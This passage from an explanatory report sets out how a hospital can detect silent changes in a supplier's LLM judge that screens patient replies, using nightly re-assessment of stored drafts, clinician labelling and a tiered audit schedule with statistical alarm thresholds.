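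A finding can stop being valid when the users change, even if the software stays the same. If the hospital takes over a clinic for recent immigrants, more adults will write in English as a second language, and the supplier's 480 drafts about adults may include few such messages. A change further up the supply chain can be harder to see. The supplier may rent the LLM behind its judge from another company, and Commey notes that such companies often update their models, sometimes without an explicit version number. The judge might then change while the version name in the hospital's log stays the same.

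The hospital can detect some of these silent changes by having the judge assess the same 200 stored drafts every night. In Shergadwala's tests, LLM judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. If the hospital's judge is equally consistent, about two of the 200 verdicts will differ from the recorded ones on a typical night, and eight or more will differ only about one night in a thousand. Eight or more changed verdicts are therefore a good reason to suspect a new version.

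Half of the 200 stored drafts should be unacceptable. If the judge's specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.40, at least 30 of the 100 verdicts on bad drafts would change. With an ordinary mix, only 20 of the drafts would be bad, and the same fall might change just six verdicts, too few to raise the alarm. The nightly run shows only that something has changed, so clinicians still have to label new drafts to find out whether the judge has become better or worse.

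Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their conditions and lapse automatically when one fails, and that auditors check each thing about as often as it is likely to change. If the hospital's gate ever begins to release replies, a schedule on these lines would suit it:

| When | What the hospital checks | What it does about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Version, prompt hash and pass mark in the log; verdicts on the 200 stored drafts | Stops unread replies after any mismatch, or if eight or more verdicts change |
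| Every week | Two clinicians label 60 randomly chosen replies that went out unread | Stops unread replies if seven or more are unacceptable, and contacts the patients concerned |
| Every month | Coverage table; changes in medical guidance | Sends any new or affected group to clinicians until it has tested the judge on that group |
| Every quarter | The 780 weekly labels together; the supplier's list of changes | Stops unread replies if the 95% interval lies above 5% |
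| Every year | Full local test; the supplier's written answers | Stops unread replies until both are complete |
| After notice of a change | Full local test of the new version | Keeps the old version until the new one passes |
| After notice of withdrawal | Logs, labelled drafts and a possible replacement | Returns to full reading by clinicians on the last day unless a replacement has passed |

The weekly sample of 60 replies takes four hours of clinicians' time. It can come from the 200 replies that the quality department already scores with its reporting judge, so the clinicians' ratings would also provide the first ground truth for checking that judge. The alarm goes off if seven or more of the 60 replies are bad. If 3.6% of unread replies are bad, this will happen by chance about once in three years. If the rate jumps to 14%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is about three in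 four.

A smaller rise is harder to catch. At a rate of 7%, the weekly alarm would go off only about one week in eight. The 780 labels collected over a quarter would include about 55 bad replies, giving an interval of roughly 5.5% to 9.1%, and the hospital would know that it had exceeded its limit. By then, several thousand patients a week would have received replies under a finding that no longer held, so the hospital should also want its supplier to tell it about changes before they happen.
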